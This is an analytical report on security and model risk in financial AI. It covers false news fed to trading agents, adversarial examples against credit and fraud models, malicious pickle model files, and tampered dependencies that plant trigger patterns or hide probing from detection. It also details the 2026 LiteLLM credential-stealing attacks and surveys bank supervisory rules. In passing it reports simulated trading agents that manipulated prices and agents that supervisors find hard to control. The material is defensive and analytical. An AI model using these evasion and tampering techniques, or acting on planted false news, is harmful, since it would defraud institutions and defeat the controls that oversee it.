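### Checking the source of a story

A false report of an arrest can be identical to a true one. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 urgent reports a year, ten of them false but worded like the rest. A filter that blocks eight of the false reports because of their wording would also block about 792 of the 990 true ones. The agent would be safer but would miss most of the news it was supposed to act on.

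To check the source, the agent could look outside the text for confirmation, such as a company filing that confirms a resignation or a stock exchange notice that confirms a trading halt. Wang and Saxena suggest acting only on claims that the company itself has signed or filed. This would keep the agent from acting on an anonymous post, but it would also delay its response to true stories that reporters publish before the company confirms them.

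Confirming the source of a story does not show that the story is true. The 2013 tweet would have passed a source check because the hackers posted it from the Associated Press's real account. A second news agency with its own reporters could have exposed it, but waiting for that agency would also delay trades on true stories.

The second source has to be independent. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) points out that trading systems often score each article separately, so an event can count too heavily when many outlets reprint the same story. A system could then treat ten copies of one false report as ten confirmations. *TrustTrade* (2026) gives more weight to agents' reports that it scores as credible and that agree with one another, but a language model still writes those reports and may omit or distort facts. Agreement among agents that read the same false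 story adds no new evidence.

Comparing a story with recent prices can also help. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of market history, and the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 out of 60. But surprising but true news doesn't fit recent prices either, so a strict check could make the agent ignore it.

An owner can also limit the damage without deciding whether a story is true. Wang and Saxena propose capping the share of an account that an agent can trade on one unconfirmed report. With $20,000 available, a 10% cap would reduce a $16,000 trade to $2,000. If the price then moved 5% against the trade, the loss would be $100 instead of $800. The researchers have not tested this cap. Repeated false stories could still lead the agent to build a large position unless the owner also limited the total.

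In an earlier review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading agents. None both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' reports. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news suppliers record the source and retrieval time of every headline, and keep both the original code and the version readers see. Comparing the two versions could reveal hidden text, but not a false story written in plain words.

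Trading firms would need similar records for each decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found only one system that logs how evidence led to a trade. Without such a log, an investigator might find a false story online but be unable to show that it caused a particular trade.

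## Flaws and tampering in open-source machine-learning software

A trading agent that checks the source of every story is still unsafe if someone has tampered with the software that connects it to its language model. In 2026 attackers twice published tampered versions of one such package, the open-source LiteLLM, to steal access keys from the machines that installed it. Credit and fraud models have a similar weakness because developers usually build them with open-source packages such as XGBoost, scikit-learn and PyTorch.

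### What a patch can and cannot fix

A bug in a package differs from a weakness in what a model has learned. Suppose the library that runs the invented lender's model has a bug and reads one late payment as none. The applicant with a debt ratio of 30% and one late payment then scores 7.6% instead of 13.0% and gets the loan. Every lender that uses the library has the same bug, and each can fix it by installing a corrected version.

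The software correctly calculated the 9.98% score for the applicant who overstated income. Any library, open-source or proprietary, would calculate the same score from the same form and weights, so there is no faulty code to fix. The lender could retrain the model, but that changes the scores of honest applicants too, and in the LendingClub experiments adversarial training made one network approve every applicant. Replacing the model may not help either, because an input that fools one model often fools another.

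In *Hacking AI*, a 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn warned that developers often cannot patch machine-learning vulnerabilities as they would patch ordinary software. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) still listed adversarial examples among the unresolved weaknesses of models. A bank that promptly installs every update therefore fixes the known bugs in its software, but its models remain exposed to evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples.

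### Model files that run programs

Developers often share trained models as files. Many save them with pickle, a standard tool in the Python programming language for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these instructions can also make the computer run other code. An attacker who adds harmful instructions can take control of a bank's computer as soon as an employee loads the file.

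*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines how five widely used frameworks save and load models. Each framework has a format that can run code and at least one safer option.

| Framework | Format that can run code | Safer option | Drawback of the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Pickle file of the whole model | Restricted loading, which accepts only arrays of numbers and basic types | The user must supply the model's structure separately |
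| scikit-learn | Pickle and similar formats | Skops, which rejects unfamiliar types until the user approves them | The user has to judge which types are safe |
| Keras | Files loaded with "safe mode" off | Safe mode, which blocks untrusted custom code | The user must register custom parts first |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Checkpoints, which hold only the weights | The user must supply the model's structure separately |
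| XGBoost | Pickle file | JSON, a text format for data | Some training settings need a separate file |

The XGBoost option matters most for credit scoring, where European banks mainly use tree-based models. A boosted tree consists of questions, thresholds and numbers to add up, so a plain data file can describe it without code. This format has everything a bank needs to score loans, because the settings it omits matter only for further training.

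Even in a safer format, a model file may be able to run code if there is a mistake in the software that turns its description into a working model. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws of this kind in tools advertised as secure, including the first officially recognised vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let an attacker run any code. Their survey of practitioners also found that reassuring names and documentation made people trust security settings more than they should.

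PyTorch's restricted loading also had a flaw, listed as CVE-2026-24747 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A specially made file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code even with the restriction switched on. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. A bank that followed the advice to use restricted loading is still exposed if it runs an older version.

### Harmful files that scanners miss

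Websites that host shared models try to catch harmful files before anyone downloads them. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face, which hosts more than 2.1 million models, checks every upload with antivirus software, lists suspicious components in pickle files, and uses scanners from two security companies. Kaggle, another large host, does not publicly document such scans. It relies mainly on running models in isolated cloud workspaces, which does not protect a bank that downloads a model to its own computers.

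A scanner can fail because its list of suspicious components is incomplete, or because it reads a file differently from the program that loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported that two models on Hugging Face contained malicious code that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. The files were damaged, so the scanner could not read them properly, but the malicious code could still run before the damage caused an error.

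A stricter scanner also flags more harmless files, just as a stricter fraud detector flags more legitimate transactions. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 2.1 million models, it would produce about 2,100 false alarms, and users might learn to ignore the warnings. A bank can limit the damage from a malicious file the scanner misses by first opening files on an isolated machine that holds no customer data or access keys.

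### 305 dependencies against 14

A bank that trains all its own models still has to trust the packages it uses and their dependencies. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, a Hugging Face package for language models and other neural networks. Requests, which many Python programs use to communicate with websites, had 14, even counting those only its developers need. None of the packages from the 50 most popular Linux projects had more than 150.

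To see why the number matters, suppose each dependency has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing malicious code in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n dependencies contains it is:

1 − 0.9999^n

This gives 0.14% for 14 dependencies and 3.0% for 305. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and real attackers favor popular packages, but the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of packages. A bank that doesn't need all of a package's optional features may also install fewer than 305.

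A single bad dependency can affect a whole Python program because the packages it loads share the same memory. Even a package for drawing charts can read and change the weights of a credit model in the same program. If a tampered charting package lowered the invented lender's weight on late payments from 0.6 to 0.2, the applicant with a 13.0% risk would score 9.1%, as in the earlier poisoning example. But the change would take effect at once, without false records or retraining, and the model's file on disk would remain correct.

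### Sabotage that does not look like malware

Security software usually detects malware by its behavior, such as contacting an unfamiliar server or using sensitive operating-system functions. Changing a number in memory involves neither. Gao and colleagues assume that the victim already monitors for such behavior and describe ways a tampered dependency could weaken a model without exhibiting it.

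For example, the dependency could make a model give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever the input contains a secret pattern. It could also replace a safe method of shrinking images with an unsafe one, so that a specially prepared picture turns into a different one when shrunk. A bank that checks photos of identity documents might then be vulnerable to an attack that its original software would have resisted.

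A tampered dependency could also disable a defence. Some companies look for inputs that fall unusually close to a model's threshold, because they may be a sign that someone is probing the model. The dependency could make those inputs appear far from the threshold without changing the model's decisions, so the company wouldn't notice them.

Gao and colleagues show that Python allows such changes, but they do not measure how much accuracy a working model would lose or report a case of criminals making these changes. They do cite a real but more ordinary incident from December 2022, when one of PyTorch's dependencies contained malicious code that could steal data from users' machines.

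A bank could look for sabotage by scoring the same loans on a separate, clean computer. This would reveal the changed weight, because one computer would give 13.0% and the other 9.1%, but it would miss a secret pattern that never appears in the test loans. Checks inside the same program are unreliable because a tampered package could change them too.

Gao and colleagues recommend searching the source code of every dependency for attempts to alter other packages, and having someone who understands attacks on models review the results. They also encourage developers of security-critical systems to move packages from Python to compiled languages, which have more security features. Either measure would be a lot of work for a bank with hundreds of dependencies.

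### What developers discuss in 100 projects

One might expect machine-learning developers to discuss these risks more, because their projects have more to lose. To test this, Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to search problem reports and proposed code changes for mentions of safeguards against supply-chain attacks. They searched 549,635 from 50 popular machine-learning projects and 302,033 from 50 popular Linux projects. In a sample of 200 that two researchers checked by hand, the models had found 97.8% of the relevant discussions, but about a fifth of what they flagged was irrelevant.

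The two groups were similar, and safeguards made up a small share of discussions in most projects. The share was 1.40% for PyTorch, 1.83% for TensorFlow and 0.87% for Keras. Some projects built on such frameworks or used alongside them had higher shares, such as 4.67% for SHAP, a package for explaining a model's predictions.

Even these figures overstate developers' concern about attackers. The most widely discussed safeguard was version pinning, which means specifying exactly which version of a dependency to install. It came up at least ten times in 21 of the 50 machine-learning projects, but mostly because developers wanted their programs to keep giving the same results. Only six projects discussed isolating code from other code at least ten times.

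Most projects accepted around 75% to 90% of proposed security changes. PyTorch accepted 737 of 1,148, or 64%. In two cases, a contributor proposed dropping optional dependencies to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack, and the maintainers declined because they saw little value in it. The acceptance rates are only a rough guide, because developers sometimes submit the same change twice and the project needs only one.

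A count of public discussions also does not measure how secure a project is. A team may handle security in private, and a project with good safeguards may have little to discuss. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that machine-learning developers do not seem to compensate for having more dependencies by paying more attention to them.

### How a security scanner led attackers to LiteLLM

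LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers, and tracks the cost. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that this puts the most valuable keys of a company's AI systems in one place. People and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python users download packages.

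The March 2026 attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Akamai, an internet security company, reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP exploited a badly configured automated process at Trivy to steal an access token, which works like a password. The group used the token to attack Trivy on March 19, three weeks after the theft.

LiteLLM's release pipeline, the system that tests and publishes new versions, then automatically installed the compromised Trivy, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). LiteLLM used Trivy to make its software safer, but installing the compromised version exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. On March 24, the attackers used the token to release two tampered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

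The malware collected cloud passwords, keys for logging in to other computers and keys for AI services, and sent them to the attackers. NHS England warned that the malware ran every time Python started in the affected environment, even if no program used LiteLLM. It could also survive a restart. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), it could spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's programs together.

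Users noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. Trend Micro explains that the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. FutureSearch, an outside user, was the first to alert PyPI. Someone with control of the LiteLLM owner's account closed a public report of the problem as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

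LiteLLM says the tampered versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports a similar figure from Daniel Hnyk, who used PyPI's public data to count 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI gives a much longer exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. NHS England gives times of 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or about three hours.

PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the site and gives a more detailed timeline. It received the first report 79 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 72 minutes later. If that is right, nobody had reported the malware after 40 minutes, so the shorter figures may cover only part of the exposure.

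The malware was downloaded about 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or roughly 780 times a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM. PyPI concludes from these figures that 40% to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version, which explains why the malware spread so fast. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not restrict its version tightly enough to exclude the malware. A bank's developers could therefore have installed the malware without ever choosing LiteLLM.

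The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download a package thousands of times. In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) estimated that the attack might have affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. SC Media notes that CloudSEK calls this "reconstructed exposure" and says it needs independent verification.

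CloudSEK's pipeline estimate is more than three times PyPI's download count, and the two are hard to reconcile. Some companies keep a local copy of a package and distribute it to many machines, which could explain part of the gap. CloudSEK may also have counted pipelines that the thieves could reach with stolen keys, including ones that had not installed LiteLLM.

After the attack, LiteLLM paused new releases and rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. On March 30 it published a clean version, 1.83.0, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones.

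### The key that nobody revoked

Those changes did not prevent a second attack in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to May 27, when someone at the company mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they needed to revoke the exposed keys, but they never revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later.

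On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the internal tool, which LiteLLM had built so that AI agents could propose changes to its code. The tool held an unrestricted access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM stores its code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account. With it, the attacker controlled all of LiteLLM's code and could also steal tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM's releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used the owner's token to make the release system take its code from a malicious source, then used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Wang points out that the stricter rule might not have helped, since the owner's token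 would have let the attacker remove it.

The tampered version, 1.107.0, appeared on October 21 at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI version was frozen by 13:23. The company took until 14:20 to remove the tampered Docker images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs) because it had to wake the people with access.

The malware again ran whenever Python started. Cornelißen, citing the security firm SafeDep, reports that it also stole passwords saved in web browsers and installed a backdoor, which lets an attacker return later. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

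| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A compromised security scanner | A published key that still worked |
| Tampered versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | 46,996 (Hnyk) or over 119,000 (PyPI) | About 49,000 (Wiz) |
| Official Docker images | Safe | Tampered |

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Update*, explain that the Docker image was safe in March because it used pinned dependencies. In October, the attacker controlled the system that built the images. Cornelißen notes that this official system also signed the release. A digital signature shows who published software, so it gave users false reassurance once the attacker could publish as LiteLLM.

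### Whether any bank was a victim

None of these reports names a bank as a victim of either attack. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data...* (2026) lists two financial companies that are not banks, the London Stock Exchange Group and the insurer Munich Re, among the organisations whose credentials the March attackers collected. Martin reported on October 26 that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October attack.

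That does not show that every bank escaped. A company may not know that its keys were stolen, or may choose not to announce it. Stolen keys can also keep working for a long time. TechRadar reports that researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys stolen in March nearly five months later and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

Stealing a key does not by itself change a model's predictions, and neither attack is known to have changed a loan score or let a fraudulent payment through. A thief with a bank's cloud key might read customer records or use AI services at the bank's expense. The thief might also be able to replace one of the bank's stored models, which could cause wrong predictions, but the reports describe no such case.

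The October thieves seem to have wanted free computing. Within about four and a half hours of the release, they were testing stolen keys for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use. PyPI had blocked the package almost three hours earlier. Removing the malware was therefore not enough, and LiteLLM told users to replace every password and key that the infected computer could reach.

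In March the thieves went after software publishers as well. PyPI says that malware of this type searches for publishing tokens, which attackers then use to tamper with more packages. In the same campaign, the thieves also tampered with Telnyx, a package for a communications service, and the altered version stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Australian police have since charged two men accused of belonging to TeamPCP.

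### Waiting before an update

PyPI recommends that developers use a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the dependency's file. If an attacker changes that file, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops. A lock file made before March 24 would have kept out both tampered versions, but one made during the attack would have recorded the malware as the correct version.

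A bank can also refuse to install any version until it has been public for a few days. A three-day delay would have protected it from both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI blocked the tampered versions within about three hours. But the delay would also leave the bank exposed for three more days to known bugs, such as the one PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0. PyPI therefore advises developers to scan for known vulnerabilities as well, and to exempt urgent security fixes from the delay.

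The three-day delay works only if somebody finds the malware within those three days. In March, users of the new version reported the problem after their machines crashed. If everyone waited, PyPI would depend more on the security researchers who scan new packages, and malware without an obvious bug might still be there on the fourth day.

### Whether closed software is safer

A bank could instead buy closed software, whose source code only the supplier can see. Outsiders cannot submit changes to it, and the supplier can test each update before customers receive it. The October attack gives some evidence that this protects customers. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

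But those customers were safe because their version came through a separate channel, which an open-source project can also have. Users of the public Docker image had the same protection in March but not in October. The mistakes behind the October attack, a key that nobody revoked and a token with too many permissions, could happen at any software company.

Attackers have also tampered with closed products. In 2020, customers of the American company SolarWinds installed network-management software updates that contained a backdoor. The victims included US government agencies, and SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the updates. Those customers could not inspect the source code, and they had good reason to trust an update from the supplier.

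Closed software often contains open-source packages. A bank that buys a fraud detector may be running PyTorch or LiteLLM inside it without knowing, and has to wait for the supplier to replace a bad version. Most firms in the 2026 British survey did not report deep knowledge of the AI they bought. A bank cannot search its systems for a dangerous package unless it has been told which packages they contain, though rules on outside suppliers can require more disclosure.

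The main argument for open code is that many people can inspect it and repair it quickly. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) gives evidence that they can inspect it. Researchers at Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search LiteLLM's code for flaws. They found one that let outsiders connect without a valid key and another that let a logged-in user take over the machine. They also scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM systems on the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key.

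Attackers can use the same tools on the same public code, so openness helps users only if defenders find a flaw first or repair it before attackers exploit it. Many of the weak systems had no flaw in their code, but their owners had left the default key in place. Inspecting LiteLLM's source would not have revealed this.

Inspection did little against the two tampered releases. A crash exposed the first one. In the second, the release system took its code from the attacker's repository, so someone who read LiteLLM's public code that morning could have found nothing wrong. They would have had to examine the package that users downloaded to catch the malware. Once people were suspicious, openness helped SafeDep take the package apart and publish what the malware stole by the next day.

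The LiteLLM cases do not show whether open software is repaired faster than closed software. PyPI and LiteLLM removed the tampered versions within hours, but withdrawing a bad release is much easier than fixing a flaw in a legitimate one, and there is no comparable closed product. The number of people available to make repairs may matter more than the license. A bank that relies on a package with two volunteer maintainers could pay for their time or assign its own engineers to help, which it cannot do with a supplier's secret code.

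Neither open-source nor closed software makes the model itself harder to fool. A closed credit model hides its weights, which makes an attack less convenient, but an applicant can still overstate income or build a copy of the model from similar data. The supplier's secrecy also makes it harder for the bank to test how the model behaves under such attacks.

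## What supervisors require and where shared models raise the stakes

If a supplier sells the same credit model to many banks, one mistake in it can affect all of them at once. Supervisors, the officials who check whether banks are safe, wrote most of their model rules with a single bank in mind. In 2026 they also warned about banks that rely on the same suppliers or react to events in the same way.

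### Ten lenders and one model

Suppose each of ten lenders has a 10% chance each year of losing £10 million to a model error. The average loss is £1 million a year per lender, or £10 million for all ten. The table compares ten separate models, whose errors are independent, with one shared model that fails for every lender or for none.

| Lenders hit in a year | Total loss | Chance with separate models | Chance with a shared model |
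|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | 34.9% | 90% |
| 1 | £10 million | 38.7% | 0% |
| 2 | £20 million | 19.4% | 0% |
| 3 to 9 | £30–90 million | 7.0% | 0% |
| 10 | £100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

For any one lender, the two cases are identical, so a supervisor who examined the lenders one by one would see no difference. The difference matters to customers because they can apply to the other nine lenders if one stops lending while it repairs its model, but have no other lender to apply to if all ten stop.

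Real lenders fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two lenders' errors, the standard deviation of the total loss (a measure of how far it typically strays from its average) is:

£10 million × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With n = 10 lenders and p = 0.1, this gives £9.5 million when ρ is 0, £18.2 million when it is 0.3 and £30 million when it is 1. Buying models from different suppliers does not guarantee a low correlation, because the models may have learned from similar data. In the LendingClub experiments, some loans altered to fool one kind of model also fooled another.

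A shared model can still be a sensible purchase. If the supplier's larger dataset halved the chance of failure to 5%, the average total loss would fall to £5 million. The ten lenders would also face a 5% chance of losing £100 million between them, but each has little reason to consider the other nine's losses.

Different models can also cause trouble together when none of them is wrong. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a November warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. The committee fears that AI agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent does what its owner intended. For example, a bank with £1 billion in cash would run out in 20 days if customers withdrew £50 million a day, but in two days if their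 agents withdrew £500 million a day.

### How much banks really share

The highest concentration figures are for computing power. DIGIT reports that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the 2026 British survey. But two banks can run different credit models in the same data centre. If the data centre fails, both banks temporarily lose the ability to score borrowers, which is a different problem from both approving the same bad loans.

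CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 survey, gives the top three suppliers' shares as 73% for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data. The figure for models is more relevant here, but it covers every kind of AI, and a supplier may sell different models to different banks. In 2026, firms still built most of their reported systems themselves. None of these figures shows how many banks use the same credit model.

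Many banks and investors rely on the same credit model from Upstart. That model was too conservative in 2025, which affected the whole platform but probably made little difference to borrowers elsewhere, since competitors were growing strongly. The pandemic is better evidence that separate models can fail together. It hurt the models of about a third of the banks that the Bank of England surveyed in 2020, which suggests that the correlation between model failures is well above zero but well below one.

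There is less evidence about trading, and the evidence that AI traders will herd comes largely from simulated markets so far. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. The article also describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by responding to each other's trades. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are running similar simulations under the name Project Logos, according to Business Quarter.

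### The rules in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for the models in American, British and EU banks.

| Rules | Status | Main scope | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026; not binding | Banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned |
| SS1/23 (UK) | In effect since May 17, 2024; amended in April 2026 | Banks approved to use their own models to calculate capital | Not among its five principles |
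| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | In application since January 17, 2025 | Computer systems of banks and most other financial firms | Covers security tests, not tests of a model's decisions |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Applies to credit models from December 2, 2027 | AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals | Named explicitly |

None of the four currently requires a bank to test a credit model against adversarial examples. The AI Act comes closest, but its requirements for these models do not yet apply.

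### American guidance

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how American banks manage models since 2011. Under the new guidance, before a bank uses a model, developers should state its purpose and test it, for example on records from a later period than the training data. Experts with enough independence and authority to force changes should then challenge the developers' work.

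Once the model is in use, the bank should compare its predictions with what happened. If the two diverge, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to its output. Doubling every score at the invented lender during the recession would be an overlay.

The new guidance is looser than SR 11-7, which called for a review of every model at least once a year. The agencies now let the timing depend on the model and its use. They also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if its model management is unsafe or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

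The agencies do ask each bank to consider its models together, including whether they rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. This could reveal that a bank's mortgage and card models share a flaw. It would not reveal a flaw shared across the ten lenders, because each would list one model and could not see the other nine lists.

### British principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023). They cover model identification and risk ranking, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do about a model's weaknesses. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole process. Under the last principle, a bank needs procedures for adjusting the output of a failing model, restricting its use and telling senior staff.

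SS1/23 applies to models from outside suppliers as well as a bank's own, whatever the technology. It therefore has no equivalent of the American exclusion for generative AI, but it is not obvious how to apply it to that technology. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this industry group discussed what SS1/23 means for prompts and for the software that fetches documents for a language model.

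SS1/23 mostly excludes smaller lenders. In *PS6/23*, the PRA limited it to banks with permission to calculate their own capital requirements, but reminded the others that they must also manage model risk. The April 2026 amendments were minor. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) gives newly approved banks 12 months to comply and applies SS1/23 to approved banks' assessments of their stress-test models.

### Europe's resilience law

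The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with computer system failures. Banks must test important systems every year, keep backups, report major incidents and plan how they would leave a critical supplier. The possible tests include reviews of open-source software, which might help a bank find a tampered package such as LiteLLM. Some banks, selected by authorities, must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years.

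These reporting and testing duties cover crashes and hacks better than wrong predictions. If a recession doubles defaults and a credit model fails to predict it, the software still works and no one has breached its security, so the bank may have no incident to report. Testers in a simulated attack might also steal the model's weights without checking whether an applicant could fool it by stating a false income.

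DORA addresses shared suppliers. Before a bank signs a contract for an important function, it must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. European authorities can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. Their first list, from November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. These measures help more with shared data centres than with shared credit models.

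### The AI Act and adversarial examples

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It specifically requires the provider (the supplier, or the bank if it built the model) to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial examples.

The article requires resilience but does not specify which attacks to test or what robust accuracy would be enough. Because adversarial training works best against the attacks used in training, a bank could test its model on only those attacks and report excellent results.

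The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new date for credit models is December 2, 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). As passed in 2024, the Act exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

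Article 15 will not apply to most of the models that criminals are known to attack, because the Act's high-risk list excludes fraud detection and face checks that only confirm a claimed identity. The list also excludes trading models, and its credit category covers loans to people, not companies.

### What supervisors warned about in 2026

Most of the year's warnings were about criminals using AI to break into banks' computers. In *When machines attack*, a BIS paper from September, Yong (2026) argues that the latest AI models can find serious software flaws and carry out complicated attacks by themselves, so attackers need less skill, time and money. Yong adds that banks can use the same abilities to find flaws first. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reports a similar warning from the Bank of England in July.

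In the 2026 British survey, 57% of firms rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats on a large scale as high or severe, and 80% gave the same rating for the next one to three years, according to DIGIT.

A break-in can make a model easier to fool, because an attacker who steals its weights doesn't have to build a copy. But these warnings are not evidence that credit or fraud models are making more mistakes. A bank that fixed every software flaw Yong describes could still lend to an applicant who overstated their income.

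Warnings about banks' own AI were fewer and more tentative. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Financial Policy Committee cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, whether they act alone or in groups. It also said common technologies and providers were linking financial firms more closely. But Business Quarter reports that the committee thinks firms have so far made only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions.

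An earlier report, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* from April 2025, described the ten lenders' problem more directly. In it, the FPC raised the possibility that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. The FPC did not claim to have found this happening.

The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) names both cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers as sources of operational risk. The American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April guidance because the technology is new and changing fast. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask the public for information on both.

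### What a bank can fall back on

A lender whose model fails has time to think. Having employees review the invented lender's 3,000 applications would be expensive but possible. At half an hour each, the work would take 1,500 hours, or about nine people for a month.

A bank has to approve or decline a card payment while the customer waits. At five minutes each, human review of 1,000,000 payments would take more than 83,000 hours. Reviewing only the 5,895 payments that the fraud model flagged in the earlier example would still take 491 hours, and most of those customers would have left the shop before their payment was reviewed.

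The bank therefore needs an automatic fallback. If it allows a tenth of a second for each decision, its software might wait half that time for the model and, if the model hasn't responded, apply a simple rule, such as refusing large payments at shops the customer has never used. The rule takes almost no time to run, but the bank has to load and test it beforehand.

The next table uses the same 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the same £5 cost per false alarm. Suppose also that the average fraud costs £200, and that the backup rule catches 40% of frauds but stops 2% of honest payments. Finally, suppose that a £100 limit at unfamiliar shops stops 1% of honest payments, and that thieves respond by taking £100 each time.

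| Option | Frauds missed | Honest payments stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model working normally | 100 | 4,995 | £45,000 |
| Model partly evaded | 400 | 4,995 | £105,000 |
| £100 limit, no model | 1,000 | 9,990 | £150,000 |
| No check | 1,000 | 0 | £200,000 |
| Backup rule, no model | 600 | 19,980 | £220,000 |

Switching off a model that thieves have partly evaded would nearly double the bank's costs, and replacing it with the backup rule would more than double them. With these numbers the rule is worse than no check, though that would change quickly once thieves noticed that the bank was accepting every payment. The limit does better, but thieves could get around it by making more payments. The cheapest response might be to keep the damaged model running and limit the riskiest payments until the bank has retrained it.

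Backup rules may also get less testing than the models they replace. The American agencies exclude simple rule-based software from their definition of a model, so a bank could spend months validating its fraud detector and almost no time on the rule that takes over when the detector fails.

Evasion and drift usually cause a model to return wrong outputs on time, so a timer that detects when a model has stopped responding will miss them. A fallback can help only after the bank notices the problem through customers' complaints or its own monitoring.

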